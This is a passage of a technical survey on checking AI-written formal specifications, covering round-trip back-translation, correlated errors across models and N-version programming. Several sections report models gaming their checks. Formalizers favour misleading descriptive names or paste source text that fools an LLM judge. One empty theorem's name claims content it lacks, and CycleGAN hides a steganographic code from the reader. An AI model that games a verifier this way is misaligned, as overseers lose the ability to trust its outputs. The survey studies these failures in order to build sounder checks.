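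Even without training, selection can favour names that help the back-translation match. *Improving autoformalization via cycle consistency and incremental type-checking using language-model probabilistic programs* steers a formalizer as it writes, using the similarity between the original text and the back-translation. The method also rules out text that Lean could never accept, and it improved formalization on two benchmarks. But Lean accepts descriptive names as readily as plain ones, so the similarity score can still favour names that help the back-translation reproduce the original wording.

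### Hidden information in translated images

A well-known, extreme case of this comes from image translation. CycleGAN learns to turn one kind of image into another and back. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained it on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. One part of the training penalty is the size of the difference G(F(x)) − x, where x is a photograph, F turns it into a map, and G turns that map back into a photograph.

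A map leaves out much of what a photograph shows, so its visible content isn't enough to reconstruct the photograph perfectly. CycleGAN, which had to produce such reconstructions, encoded information about the photograph in the map as a fine pattern that people can hardly see. The reconstructed photograph therefore looked much better than the map's visible content would allow.

Names in a specification could serve as a similar channel, because they can carry the requirement without affecting the formal meaning. CycleGAN's two translators were trained together and could develop their own code, whereas Shebzukhov's back-translator stayed fixed, so the formalizer could use only signals that the back-translator already responded to. Those signals turned out to be readable English words. If both translators were trained together on a round-trip reward, they might develop signals that a human reader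 would not notice, though nobody appears to have tested this with formal specifications.

### What FormaRL's safeguards remove

*FormaRL*, the training method of Huang and colleagues, has two safeguards that Shebzukhov's lacks. A specification earns a reward only if Lean accepts it as well formed and a language model judges that it matches the requirement. The system strips comments and metadata from the specification before the judge evaluates it.

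Huang and colleagues also trained a version without the Lean check. The formalizer quickly learned to paste sentences from the original problem into its output. The judge accepted 74.66% of these outputs, but Lean accepted only 0.27%, and none passed both. Comment stripping could not have prevented this, because the English was not in comments. When they removed the judge instead, the formalizer's theorems all compiled but had no relevant content. One was named realPartConstantImpliesConstant, but its whole content was the word False. The judge, used here only for the final test, accepted none of these outputs, so a theorem-like name was not enough to get a theorem accepted when its content was plainly missing.

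The complete system still produces hypotheses whose names describe a stronger condition than the one they contain. In one problem, the requirement assumes that the imaginary part of a function f is constant. A typical output in the paper has a hypothesis named h_im_constant, but the hypothesis is only that whenever f takes the same value at two points, the imaginary parts of those values are equal, which is true of every function. A reader who trusts the name would think the assumption is there, and comment stripping doesn't remove the name.

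To look for reward hacking, Huang and colleagues manually reviewed 100 outputs from each of two formalizers. For the one trained with *FormaRL*, people accepted 38.8% and a language model accepted 50.4%. For a formalizer built by other researchers without this reward, the figures were 25.0% and 37.4%. The language model's rate was about 12 points too high in both cases, so the training does not seem to have taught the formalizer to exploit the language model's errors. Shebzukhov's experiment has no comparable human check.

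### Back-translators that restore familiar wording

A back-translator can also take wording from its own training. *INVAR-Agri* (Oksanen, 2026) studied this with human languages, using a small language model to translate farm machine manuals from 24 languages back into English so that an English reader could check them. Oksanen planted errors in the non-English versions, such as a wrong number or "should" in place of "must", and tested the model before and after fine-tuning it on other manuals from the same manufacturer.

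Fine-tuning raised a standard quality score for the back-translations from 80.0 to 84.9 but made the check work worse. The share of back-translations that copied the English manual word for word rose from 1.3% to 21.1%. The share of planted errors that remained visible fell from 87% to 67%, excluding removed conditions, which the automatic scoring could not judge reliably. For weakened obligations, the share fell from 94% to 30%. In one case, the Estonian text said that used oil should be collected, and the fine-tuned model translated this as "must be collected".

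The training pairs help explain why. In 40% of the pairs whose English version contains an obligation such as "must", a literal back-translation of the other version would not contain one, often because the other language uses a plain imperative. The model learned to use "must" in English instructions regardless of the text it was translating. Its back-translations hid weakened obligations more often in passages close to its training text (71% to 73%) than in new ones (37% to 49%).

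The study used one small model and no formal languages, so its rates may not carry over. But developers of round-trip checks face the same choice between versions when they fine-tune a back-translator on pairs from the collection they want to check. If they select the version whose English is most similar to the original, they may select the one that is best at restoring expected wording. Testing the versions on planted errors would be a better way to choose.

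### What each remedy costs

Renaming is the most direct remedy, and a program can do it. *ALIAS* (2026) describes a procedure for TLA+, a language for specifying how systems behave over time. The procedure replaces every name the specification's author chose and leaves keywords and standard modules unchanged. Each new name is the same length as the old one, because the TLA+ parser groups conditions by the column where they start. The renamed copies still pass the parser and the model checker, a tool that explores a system's possible states. The procedure changes a median of 11 names per reference specification.

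Replacing names with placeholders makes specifications harder to read. When Shen and colleagues asked models whether a description fitted a piece of code, the share of correct descriptions that the models accepted fell by 10 to 21 percentage points with placeholders. In a round-trip check, this would mean rejecting more of the faithful specifications. The drop may be smaller for newer models. Warning the model takes less work than renaming. Shen and colleagues told models that the names might be wrong and had them substitute neutral ones before answering, which narrowed but did not close the gap between results with original and misleading names.

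Some names carry meaning that is nowhere else in the specification. If a legal vocabulary declares isParked without defining it, the solver treats it only as a property that a vehicle may or may not have. After renaming, a rule might read "if p17(v), then not p42(v)", and no back-translator could recover the law from that. Either the names have to stay or somebody has to describe each predicate. That person should write the descriptions before the formalizer starts, so that they can't depend on its output.

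Where a definition exists, it can replace the name. PutnamBench stores the answer to a problem under a separate name, and Amster and colleagues put the answer back into the text because a theorem about an unexplained name looks empty regardless of its content. The same substitution would reveal how `isSorted` is defined. It would also help with misleadingly familiar library names such as `HasSum`, which for real numbers requires more than an ordinary sum. Renaming can't help there because the name refers to the library, but the back-translator could receive the library's definition along with the specification. However, full definitions can be long and often depend on other definitions.

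Removing comments can also remove information that the back-translation needs. Suppose a requirement limits withdrawals to 500 dollars, and the specification says `amount <= 50000` with the comment "amounts are in cents". Without the comment, the back-translation gives a limit of 50,000, and the judge rejects a faithful specification. With the comment, the check relies on a statement that no verifier has tested, and if the program counts in dollars, the limit is a hundred times too high. A note on units from the system's designers is therefore legitimate context, but a comment from the formalizer is part of the output under test.

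Blind back-translation has a similar drawback when the requirement defines terms that the specification uses, such as "premium customer". A back-translator that never sees the definition can only guess what the term means or repeat it. If the back-translator is given such definitions, somebody has to check that they don't reveal the requirement.

A simple precaution is to run the check twice, once with the original names and once with placeholders. If a specification passes only with its original names, either the names misled the back-translator or the placeholders made the text too hard to follow, and a person can read the definitions to find out which. A specification that passes both times did not pass because of its names, but it may still contain a shared misreading. For example, subtraction that stops at zero looks like ordinary subtraction whether the variables are called balance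 and withdrawal or x1 and x2.

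## How often do separately built models fail on the same items?

Having a different model do the back-translation reduces shared misreadings only if the two models tend to make different mistakes. Software engineers faced the same question decades ago with *N-version programming*, in which several teams write the same program separately, a computer runs all the versions, and the majority's output counts as correct. Some advocates also proposed testing software cheaply by running two versions on many inputs and treating every output on which they agree as correct.

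In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) objected that multi-version programming works only if separately written programs rarely contain the same faults. In two earlier experiments, researchers had treated agreement between versions as a sign of correctness, so they could have missed any error that both versions shared.

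### Twenty-seven versions of one program

To test the assumption, Knight and Leveson had students at two universities write 27 programs from the same written requirements. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students could not discuss the work with each other under the rules of the experiment. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before entering the experiment. Every program got a different set of tests because a common set would have filtered out shared faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted program.

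Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. The average failure rate was 0.0007. Yet on some inputs, eight programs failed at once. If programs with that average failure rate failed independently, the chance of finding even one such input among a million would be less than one in a trillion.

Majority voting therefore helped much less than it would have if the versions had failed independently. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson give an average failure rate of 0.00004 for groups of three versions, about a seventeenth of the 0.0007 rate for a single version. With independent failures, the rate for three would be at most about 3 × 0.0007², or 0.0000015, almost 500 times lower than for a single version.

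The *Reply* answers critics, chiefly Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who blamed the result on a casual development process. Knight and Leveson point out that the critics' own experiments never tested for independence. A NASA group tested 20 programs developed by a method much like the critics' and also rejected independence.

Another objection is that the task itself made joint failures more likely. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, notes that the launch decision combines many conditions with "or". A wrong intermediate value stays hidden unless all the other conditions are false, so programs with unrelated faults tend to fail on the same inputs. Bishop estimates that this effect could multiply joint failures by ten or a hundred, and considers the task something of a worst case. But the NASA programs, which processed motion-sensor data, still failed together even though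 their task left little room for such masking.

Knight and Leveson also found that programs could fail on the same input because of faults in unrelated parts of their code. Two translators can likewise both fail on an item by making different mistakes, so a joint failure in a round trip doesn't necessarily produce a false pass.

### Why separate teams fail together

Programmers who never communicate can still write programs that fail on the same inputs if some inputs are harder than others. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) show this in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* using a function θ(x), the share of all programmers whose program would fail on input x.

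Choose two programmers at random. On a given input x, each program fails with probability θ(x), and since the programmers work separately, both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all the inputs that the programs will meet gives E[θ²]. The variance of θ is by definition E[θ²] − E[θ]², so:

```
P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)
```

The first term, E[θ]², is the probability that both programs fail if their failures are independent. The variance is positive unless θ is the same for practically every input. So when some inputs are harder than others, two randomly chosen programs fail together more often than they would under independence.

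Suppose the failure probability θ is 0 on half the inputs and 0.2 on the other half. A single program then fails on 10% of inputs. If failures were independent, two programs would both fail on 1% of inputs. They actually both fail on 2% (half of 0.2²), because the first program fails only on inputs from the harder half, where the second has a 20% chance of failing.

Adding versions can even raise the failure rate. If each version independently fails on an input with probability θ, at least two of three fail with probability 3θ² − 2θ³. If θ is 0.6 on a tenth of the inputs and 0 on the rest, a single version fails on 6% of inputs and a majority vote of three fails on about 6.5%. With a very large group, the failure rate approaches 10% because the majority is wrong on almost every hard input.

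Littlewood and Miller, in *Conceptual Modeling of Coincident Failures in Multiversion Software* (1989), extend the model to teams that use different methods, such as different programming languages. Each method then has its own function, θA or θB, and a covariance takes the place of the variance:

```
P(both fail) = E[θA·θB] = E[θA]·E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)
```

The covariance between two methods' failures can be negative, meaning they fail together less often than independence predicts. If method A fails only on one half of the inputs, 20% of the time, and method B fails only on the other half, also 20% of the time, they never fail together, although independence predicts 1%. Bishop describes a case from a nuclear reactor protection system. Two programs had faults in similar functions, but one could only give a wrong 1 and the other only a wrong 0, so at least one of them was right on every input.

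A mixed pair of programs, one from each method, never fails together more often than the average of the two same-method pairs. This is because (θA − θB)² is never negative, so E[θA·θB] is at most the average of E[θA²] and E[θB²]. But a mixed pair can fail together more often than the better same-method pair. Suppose method A fails 20% of the time on the hard half of inputs and method B fails 40% of the time there. Two A programs fail together on 2% of all inputs, two B programs on 8%, and a mixed pair on 4%, twice the rate of two A programs.

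### Language models answering the same questions

With multiple-choice tests, researchers can check whether two models fail on the same question and whether they choose the same wrong answer. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used published answers from two leaderboards, Stanford University's Helm and one run by Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. For each pair of models, they took the questions that both models had answered wrongly and counted how often the two had picked the same option.

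| | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Agreement if wrong answers were random | 12.7% | 33.3% |
| Observed agreement when both are wrong | 42.3% | 60% |
| Effect of the same company | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Effect of the same base architecture | +7.6 points | not available |
| Effect of both models being more accurate | +5.0 points | +13.5 points |

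The effects come from a regression, which estimates each factor's contribution while holding the others constant. The last row is the sum of the regression's accuracy terms for two models, each one standard deviation more accurate than average.

Choosing a model from another company with another architecture therefore helps, but not very much. On the Hugging Face data, the regression predicts about 54% agreement for two models of average accuracy that share both, and about 40% for two that share neither, so roughly two thirds of the agreement beyond chance remains. On Helm, accuracy matters far more than company.

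Models from different companies do not always err independently. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated connection between the two.

Some of this agreement may not come from a shared false belief. The baseline assumes that every wrong option is equally likely to be chosen, but test writers usually include one that looks right. If the answer key is wrong, two models that both answer correctly will also appear to share a mistake. Accurate models make few real errors, so these two causes probably account for a larger share of their apparent errors.

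Raw agreement has another problem, which is that accurate models agree mostly because they are right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure called CAPA, short for Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement:

```
CAPA = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

observed = average over questions of Σ p1(o)·p2(o)
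expected = a1·a2 + (1 − a1)·(1 − a2)·average of 1/(k − 1)
```

Here p1(o) and p2(o) are the probabilities that the two models give to option o, and the sum runs over all the options of a question. The observed agreement is the chance that the models would pick the same option if each drew its answer from its own probabilities. The two models give the correct option average probabilities of a1 and a2, and k is the number of options. The expected agreement is what two independent models with those accuracies would reach if they spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. A CAPA of 0 means the models agree no more than such a pair would, and 1 is the maximum.

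Suppose two models give the same answer to 90% of a set of four-option questions, always with full confidence. If each is 90% accurate, the expected agreement is 0.81 + 0.01/3, or about 81%, and CAPA is 0.46. If each is only 50% accurate, the expected agreement is 33% and CAPA is 0.85. The second pair is much more alike, because its models must share many wrong answers to agree that often.

Even with this correction, Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. They also found that models acting as judges favour answers from models similar to themselves. Across nine judges, the correlation between a model's score and its similarity to the judge was between 0.35 and 0.65 after they controlled for accuracy. Those judges decided whether answers were correct and did not compare requirements with back-translations, but the result is still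 a reason to be careful about using a judge that resembles the translators.

### A vote on Colombian law

Newer models show the same pattern. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, on 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

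Manrique and colleagues don't explain how they averaged this figure, so it isn't directly comparable with the 60% on Helm. If they took the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, any question that only one model missed would count as 100%.

The majority answer of all 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions. The average model scored about 75%, and the vote beat 11 of the 15, so voting helps someone who doesn't know which model is best. Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting does not help, and the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did score higher, at 90.5%. If the models' errors were independent, a majority of 15 models with the same average accuracy would be right about 98% of the time, well above the 84.3% observed.

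The shortfall fits Eckhardt and Lee's account. All 15 models answered the same 95 questions correctly, but at most three were right on each of 27 others, and voting cannot correct the answer when nearly every model is wrong. Some of those 27 questions were flawed. Several referred to a document the models had not received, and one had an answer option that read "thirty percent (10%)".

Manrique and colleagues also grouped the models by how often they gave the same answer. Claude Opus 4.5 was grouped with Gemini 3.1 Pro and not with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which comes from the same developer as Opus. Raw agreement includes shared correct answers, so this grouping may mostly reflect that the strongest models are usually right. It doesn't establish that Opus and Gemini make more of the same mistakes than the two Claude models do.

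### Programs written by AI

Writing code resembles writing specifications more than answering multiple-choice questions does. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had 12 models solve 224 contest problems in five programming languages. They discarded programs that failed three basic tests and checked whether the remaining faulty programs failed the same further tests. In an average problem, 65.9% of pairs shared significantly more failures than chance would explain. On edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum size, the figure rose to 71.8%.

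Nogueira and colleagues simulated majority votes to find out how much a different model helps. For each vote, they measured the improvement as a fraction of what would be expected if the models failed independently.

| Programs in the vote | Three programs | Five programs |
|---|---|---|
| From the same model | 27% | 24% |
| From at least two models | 44% | 44% |
| From the same prompting style | 41% | 42% |
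| From at least two prompting styles | 44% | 44% |

Using different models helps substantially but achieves less than half of the possible gain. Changing the prompt helps very little. No combination beat the strongest single model. The best pair reached a reliability of 0.97, while one of its members, GPT-OSS, reached 0.98 alone.

Here the stronger models' failures were less like those of other models, which seems to contradict the multiple-choice results. The reason may be that weak models share simple mistakes that strong ones avoid. In one problem, 254 programs used a method that was too slow for large inputs. Four models wrote 209 of them, and the strongest models wrote none. But on multiple-choice questions, strong models' remaining errors may be concentrated on questions with a particularly tempting wrong option.

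Reading the faulty code also showed that counts of shared failures can miss shared misunderstandings. For one problem, 34 faulty programs had 16 different patterns of failed tests, but most of the programs made the same basic mistake. They used totals, such as the size of a grid, where the answer depended on how the values were arranged.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeats Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI coding agents, which are models with tools for writing and running programs. The study used five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages to make 69 attempts, of which 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. On a million inputs, two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, while independent failures would have produced about 115 such cases.

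Of the 48 programs, 21 failed on at least one input, and most pairs of these failed on exactly the same inputs. The share was 65% (34 of 52) for pairs from the same agent system and 55% (87 of 158) for pairs from different systems. These counts are possible only if 16 of the 21 programs failed on one identical set of inputs. The most common fault is consistent with this overlap. To find the smallest circle that contains three points, many programs computed the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger than necessary.

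Voting still reduced the mean number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. But about a quarter of all possible groups contain at least two of the 16 programs with identical failures, and in those groups the wrong answer wins the vote. Changing the agent, the model and the programming language did not remove the misunderstanding about circles. Programs from OpenAI's Codex never failed, so the choice of agent system did matter, though mainly because some systems made fewer errors.

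### When people and models fail on different inputs

Littlewood and Miller's model suggests pairing a program with one that is more likely to fail on different inputs. In *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026) did this by pairing AI-written programs with old programs that people had submitted to a contest website. A pair counts as failing only if both programs fail on the same test. The table shows how many times less often a pair fails than a single program, for two of their three tasks.

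| Task and average failure rate | Two human programs | Two AI programs | One of each | If failures were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *3n+1*, 1 in 10,000 | 168 | 3,345 | 6,342 | 10,000 |
| *Factovisors*, 1 in 100,000 | 212 | 119 | 407 | 100,000 |

In both rows, the mixed pairs did best. For some groups of *3n+1* programs, they did better than independence predicts, so the covariance was negative. These extreme figures may be misleading. Almeida and colleagues warn that when only very reliable programs remain, a single type of fault can dominate the result, and that a weak model can appear to complement a human program when the human program accounts for nearly all of the pair's reliability.

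The *3n+1* task shows where such a difference can come from. A program receives two whole numbers and must examine every number between them. On 3,725 of the 5,000 tests, about 43% of the human programs failed, compared with about 2.5% of the programs from commercial models. The tests paired first numbers from 1 to 100 with second numbers from 1 to 50, and the first number is larger in exactly 3,725 of these pairs. Many of the human programmers probably assumed that the smaller number comes first. Smaller, openly available models also did badly on 3,725 of the tests, so pairing one of them with a human program offers much less protection.

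Raising a model's temperature, a setting that makes its output more random, made AI-written programs fail together less often on two of the three tasks, but it also reduced the number of usable programs. It did not change the benefit of pairing an AI-written program with a human-written one.

### From the same task to opposite tasks

In all these studies, the models did the same task. In a round trip, one model writes a formal expression and the other reads it. Let a(c) be the chance that the formalizer misuses a construct c, such as subtraction that stops at zero, and let b(c) be the chance that the back-translator then hides the error. If the two models err separately on each construct, then:

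```
P(misused and hidden) = E[a·b] = E[a]·E[b] + Cov(a, b)
```

The same-task studies give some idea of *a* for different models, but not of *b*. A model may write a construct wrongly in the middle of a long task and still read it correctly when reading is its only task. Suppose the formalizer misuses half of the constructs 20% of the time and never misuses the others. If the back-translator reads the first half perfectly, no errors stay hidden. If it always reads them as the formalizer meant them, every error stays hidden, and the hidden-error rate is 10%. Both results are possible with the same overlap between the two models' *writing* errors.

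When one model does both translations, a single misunderstanding can cause both errors, so the formula can fail for the same reason as Karia and colleagues' calculation. The same-model figures for AI-written code may therefore understate the problem.

Other differences make the same-task studies too pessimistic a guide to round-trip checks. Bishop reports that gaps and ambiguities in the written requirements were the main cause of shared faults in many of the early experiments, because every team had to guess the intended meaning. In a blind round trip, the back-translator never reads the requirement. If the formalizer resolves an ambiguity wrongly, an accurate back-translation will describe that choice, and the judge or the requirement's author can object.

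The figures apply more directly to checks in which two formalizers do the same task, such as *Clover*'s comparison of the annotations with a newly generated set. An ambiguous phrase or an unstated condition in the requirement can mislead both formalizers, as the order of two numbers apparently misled many of the contest programmers.

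## Does a different model, formal language or kind of translator reduce the shared error?

The most direct remedy for a shared misreading is to have one model family write the specification and another translate it back. None of the experiments described so far compares this arrangement with using the same family for both steps. Researchers have instead changed the model that diagnoses failures, the judge, or the back-translator for specifications that no model wrote.

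### Changing the model that diagnoses failures

When the solver finds that two formalizations of a legal rule differ, Amrollahi and colleagues ask a model which of the three translation steps went wrong. With GPT-5.2 in every role, 124 of 150 traffic rules and 60 of 76 wildlife rules passed after repair. When Claude Opus 4.6 made the diagnoses and GPT-5.2 still did the translating and repairing, the totals rose to 136 and 72. In two repeat runs with GPT-5.2 making the diagnoses, 122 and 126 traffic rules passed, along with 61 and 60 wildlife rules. The gain from using Claude is therefore larger than the variation between the GPT-5.2 runs.

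The swap seems to have raised agreement between the formalizations more than their faithfulness to the rules. GPT-5.2's diagnoses had placed the fault in the first step, from the rule to the specification, in 83% of cases on traffic rules and 97% on wildlife rules. With Claude, those figures were 48% and 45%, so a larger share of the repairs changed only the later translations. Claude's diagnoses may have been right, but the evidence is thin. On 11 failed rules from runs in which Claude did everything, a human annotator picked the same faulty step as Claude seven times.

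The gain also doesn't show that Claude could detect errors that GPT-5.2 could not. The prompt told the model to check the steps in order and stop at the first mismatch. When the researchers removed that instruction, GPT-5.2 identified the first step as the faulty one in only 9% of traffic diagnoses and 16% of wildlife diagnoses.

Across both areas of law, the swap raised the number of passing rules from 184 to 208 out of 226. The researchers also measured drift by comparing each rule with its back-translation, and the number of drifted rules fell only from 44 to 39. The human check described earlier included none of GPT-5.2's specifications.

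### Changing the back-translator or the judge

Amster and colleagues varied the judge and the back-translator in their round trip. In this comparison, the judge saw the specification as well as the back-translation. As before, each score is the average of the percentage of faithful specifications accepted and the percentage of wrong ones caught.

| Back-translator | Judge | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq | Dafny |
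|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.8 | 87.2 | 83.5 | 91.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.6 Luna | 82.0 | 85.9 | 82.8 | 87.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 82.2 | 83.8 | 77.9 | 81.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 95.2 | 96.1 | 92.8 | 95.3 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 94.7 | 95.0 | 91.7 | 95.3 |

Changing the judge moved the score by up to 14.9 points. Replacing Claude Haiku with Gemini as back-translator, so that Gemini was both judge and back-translator, moved it by at most 1.1 points, which is within the margin of error. On this benchmark, the quality of the judge matters far more than whether the judge and the back-translator are related.

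The result is not evidence about the pairing of formalizer and back-translator, because this benchmark has no formalizer. The judge also had the specification itself, so it could correct a bad back-translation. A weak or biased back-translator might do more harm when the judge sees only the English.

### Judges from two families

A second judge from another model family might catch a mismatch that the first misses. In *Beyond Compilation*, a Lean statement counted as faithful only if it compiled and both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored it at least 9 out of 10. In an earlier version of the benchmark, with 400 statements from graduate textbooks, GPT-5.2 accepted 248 formalizations by an agent that also ran on GPT-5.2, and Gemini rejected only six of those. Across the other groups of systems, Gemini rejected between 1% and 2% of what GPT-5.2 had accepted.

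So few rejections could mean that GPT-5.2 made few mistakes or that Gemini missed the same ones. A later re-examination suggests that Gemini did miss some. *Beyond LLM Judge* (Mei and Douglas, 2026) applied a mix of language-model checks and mechanical tests to 351 of the 400 statements, and experts reviewed the warnings. They found 18 translation defects and 43 defects in the source text among the 245 statements that GPT-5.2 had accepted.

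The 351 statements appear to be the agent's outputs, because Mei and Douglas excluded 42 that did not compile, and exactly 42 of the agent's outputs failed to compile. If they are, Gemini had rejected at most six of the 245, and at least 12 of the 18 mistranslations had passed both judges. A human reviewer had also been too generous, confirming 130 of 133 randomly sampled accepted outputs. That implies an error rate of 2.3% in the sample, compared with 7.3% for the 18 defects in 245 statements.

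The 43 source defects, by contrast, are errors in the original statements, which a faithful translation preserves. In one case, the claimed inequality fails for the function e^z. The Lean version has the same inequality, so judges of faithfulness were right to accept it.

Newer language models flagged 15 of the 18 mistranslations in Mei and Douglas's language-model check. GPT-5.5 compared each Lean statement directly with its source and also judged a back-translation by Gemini 3.1 Pro. Only the mechanical tests found the other three. The earlier judges' shared mistakes may therefore have come as much from their limited ability as from a misreading common to all language models.

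In one case from *Beyond Compilation*, the two judges did disagree about a Lean default. The requirement is that any nonempty set of real matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. Lean's library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as zero, so the set containing only the zero matrix satisfies the Lean version's assumptions but doesn't contain the identity. GPT-5.2 gave this version 6 points and Gemini gave it 10, as did one of the three human reviewers. With Gemini as the only judge, it would have passed. But both models accepted the `HasSum` statement described earlier.

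GPT-5.2 showed little sign of favouring specifications from its own model family when it judged two newer models on the benchmark's current 227 statements. It accepted 83.3% of the statements from each of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Nobody reviewed the accepted outputs, so their accuracy could still differ between the two models.

GPT-5.2 was probably too strict with both. It rejected 54 of their outputs that compiled, and a review by Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol classified only four of these as translation errors. The reviewers could share mistakes with the models they reviewed, and Opus 5.5 was reviewing its own work. But for nine pairs of outputs that GPT-5.2 had graded differently, Lean proved the two statements equivalent, which settles those cases without relying on a model's judgment.

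### Gemini reading errors from a real project

Mei and Douglas also tested blind back-translation using models from different model families. The statements came from their own project, a Lean version of a reference work on mathematical functions published by NIST, the US standards agency. Gemini 3.1 Pro received the Lean statement and its definitions, without comments, and translated them into English. GPT-5.5 then compared the English with the source.

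This round trip caught 152 of 160 planted errors (95%) but only 13 of 17 natural errors, which had arisen during the project (76%). It passed 59 of 80 statements that were nearly all correct (74%). A correct statement was therefore about 15 times as likely to pass as one with a planted error, but only about three times as likely to pass as one with a natural error. The second ratio is close to the best that same-model round trips achieved on natural errors.

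Seventeen errors are too few for a firm estimate. The sample may also be unfair to back-translation, because the project used the same kind of check, and errors it missed may have been more likely to end up in the project's history. Mei and Douglas don't say which model wrote the statements and didn't repeat the test with a back-translator from the judge's family.

Missing conditions were the hardest planted errors for this round trip to catch. Mei and Douglas removed part of the source content from 12 statements, and back-translation exposed only seven of them. GPT-5.5 caught all 12 when it compared the Lean directly with the source. Gemini may have restored some of the missing content when it translated the Lean into English, or GPT-5.5 may have overlooked its absence in the translation. Using a model from a different family doesn't necessarily help with either problem, since any capable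 model can fill in what a familiar theorem usually says.

### Two formal languages built for one task

Changing the formal language could expose a misreading because the same symbol can behave differently in each language. For natural numbers, 2 − 3 is 0 in Lean but −1 in Dafny. A model that treats both minus signs as ordinary subtraction would write specifications with different meanings, and comparing them could reveal the mistake. But comparing a Lean statement with a Dafny contract requires translating one into the other, which can introduce new errors.

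Dai and colleagues avoid this problem by building two new languages for each task out of a single existing one, SMT-LIB, the standard input language of SMT solvers. They call the pair *contrapuntal languages*, after counterpoint in music, in which independent melodies fit together. The method uses no back-translation and works as follows:

1. A model writes ten ordinary specifications of the requirement in SMT-LIB. Some or all of them may be wrong.
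2. A program cuts each specification into pieces and makes every piece a building block of a new language. It does this twice, cutting in different places. A solver ensures that each of the ten specifications can be built in both languages but never with the same structure.
3. The model formalizes the requirement ten more times in each language.
4. A program replaces the blocks with the SMT-LIB text they stand for, and the solver compares the specifications across the two languages. The method accepts a specification if it is equivalent to at least one from the other language.

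A simplified, invented example uses the sorting specification. An underscore marks a gap that the model has to fill.

```
Language 1:  A(_)    = ascending(output) and _
             B       = same_elements(output, input)

Language 2:  C(_, _) = _ and _
             D       = ascending(output)
             E       = same_elements(output, input)
```

The complete specification is A(B) in the first language and C(D, E) in the second. Both expand to the same text, but the model has to assemble them differently. Block A leaves a gap next to the ascending-order condition, so a model that omits the same-elements condition in the second language may still include it in the first. If the languages differed only in block names, the model could repeat the same structure in both, and the comparison would be little different from giving it the same task twice.

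The table gives the percentage of accepted specifications that were correct. The "most common meaning" method groups 30 specifications by logical equivalence and accepts the largest group.

| Benchmark and model | No check | Round trip | Most common meaning | Contrapuntal languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+, GPT-5.4 mini | 21.4 | 28.3 | 41.7 | 52.3 |
| HumanEval+, Qwen3.6-Flash | 37.9 | 59.8 | 62.7 | 68.5 |
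| HumanEval+, Qwen3.6-Flash with extended reasoning | 49.0 | 76.0 | 69.9 | 81.3 |
| LiveCodeBench, GPT-5.4 mini | 9.0 | 11.1 | 27.7 | 50.4 |
| LiveCodeBench, Qwen3.6-Flash | 21.4 | 33.3 | 44.5 | 55.6 |
| LiveCodeBench, Qwen3.6-Flash with extended reasoning | 32.1 | 42.7 | 60.8 | 68.7 |

Contrapuntal languages did best in every row of the table. Compared with no check, they multiplied the odds that a specification was correct by 3.6 to 10, while the round trip multiplied them by 1.3 to 3.3. In the table, a specification counts as correct if the solver confirmed at least 80% of the task's correct outputs and rejected none. When the solver had to confirm all of them, the round trip did slightly better in the third row, at 70.6% against 68.8%.

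Much of the improvement may come from filtering out hard tasks, as described earlier for the longer round trip. The method accepted at least one specification for 30% of HumanEval+ tasks and 9% of LiveCodeBench tasks, while the round trip did so for 65% and 52%. The models' initial attempts included a correct specification for only 39% and 13% of tasks, so the round trip must have accepted wrong specifications for many tasks. Returning no specification is better for those tasks.

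Dai and colleagues also measured directly whether errors became less alike. When two wrong specifications came from different contrapuntal languages instead of ordinary SMT-LIB, the share of pairs with the same meaning fell from 25.2% to 21.9% on HumanEval+ and from 10.1% to 5.7% on LiveCodeBench. The share fell by nearly half on LiveCodeBench, the harder benchmark, but by only about an eighth on HumanEval+.

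To test whether the different structures matter, they split the initial specifications at random into two halves and built one language from each half, with no rule about structure. The share of accepted specifications that were correct fell by 15% on average, in relative terms, and by 34.5% when every task counted equally. The random split could also leave one language unable to express a correct specification found only in the other half, so this test doesn't fully isolate the effect of structure.

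Comparing two languages can't correct an error that all the initial attempts share. The researchers counted 216 failures across all settings. In 39% of them, a wrong specification was accepted, and in most of those cases none of the initial specifications was correct. If all ten attempts at sorting omit the same-elements condition, no block in either language will express it. If the model misunderstands an SMT-LIB symbol, the misused symbol ends up in the blocks of both languages. The other 61% produced no accepted specification, most often because no specification from one language matched any from the other.

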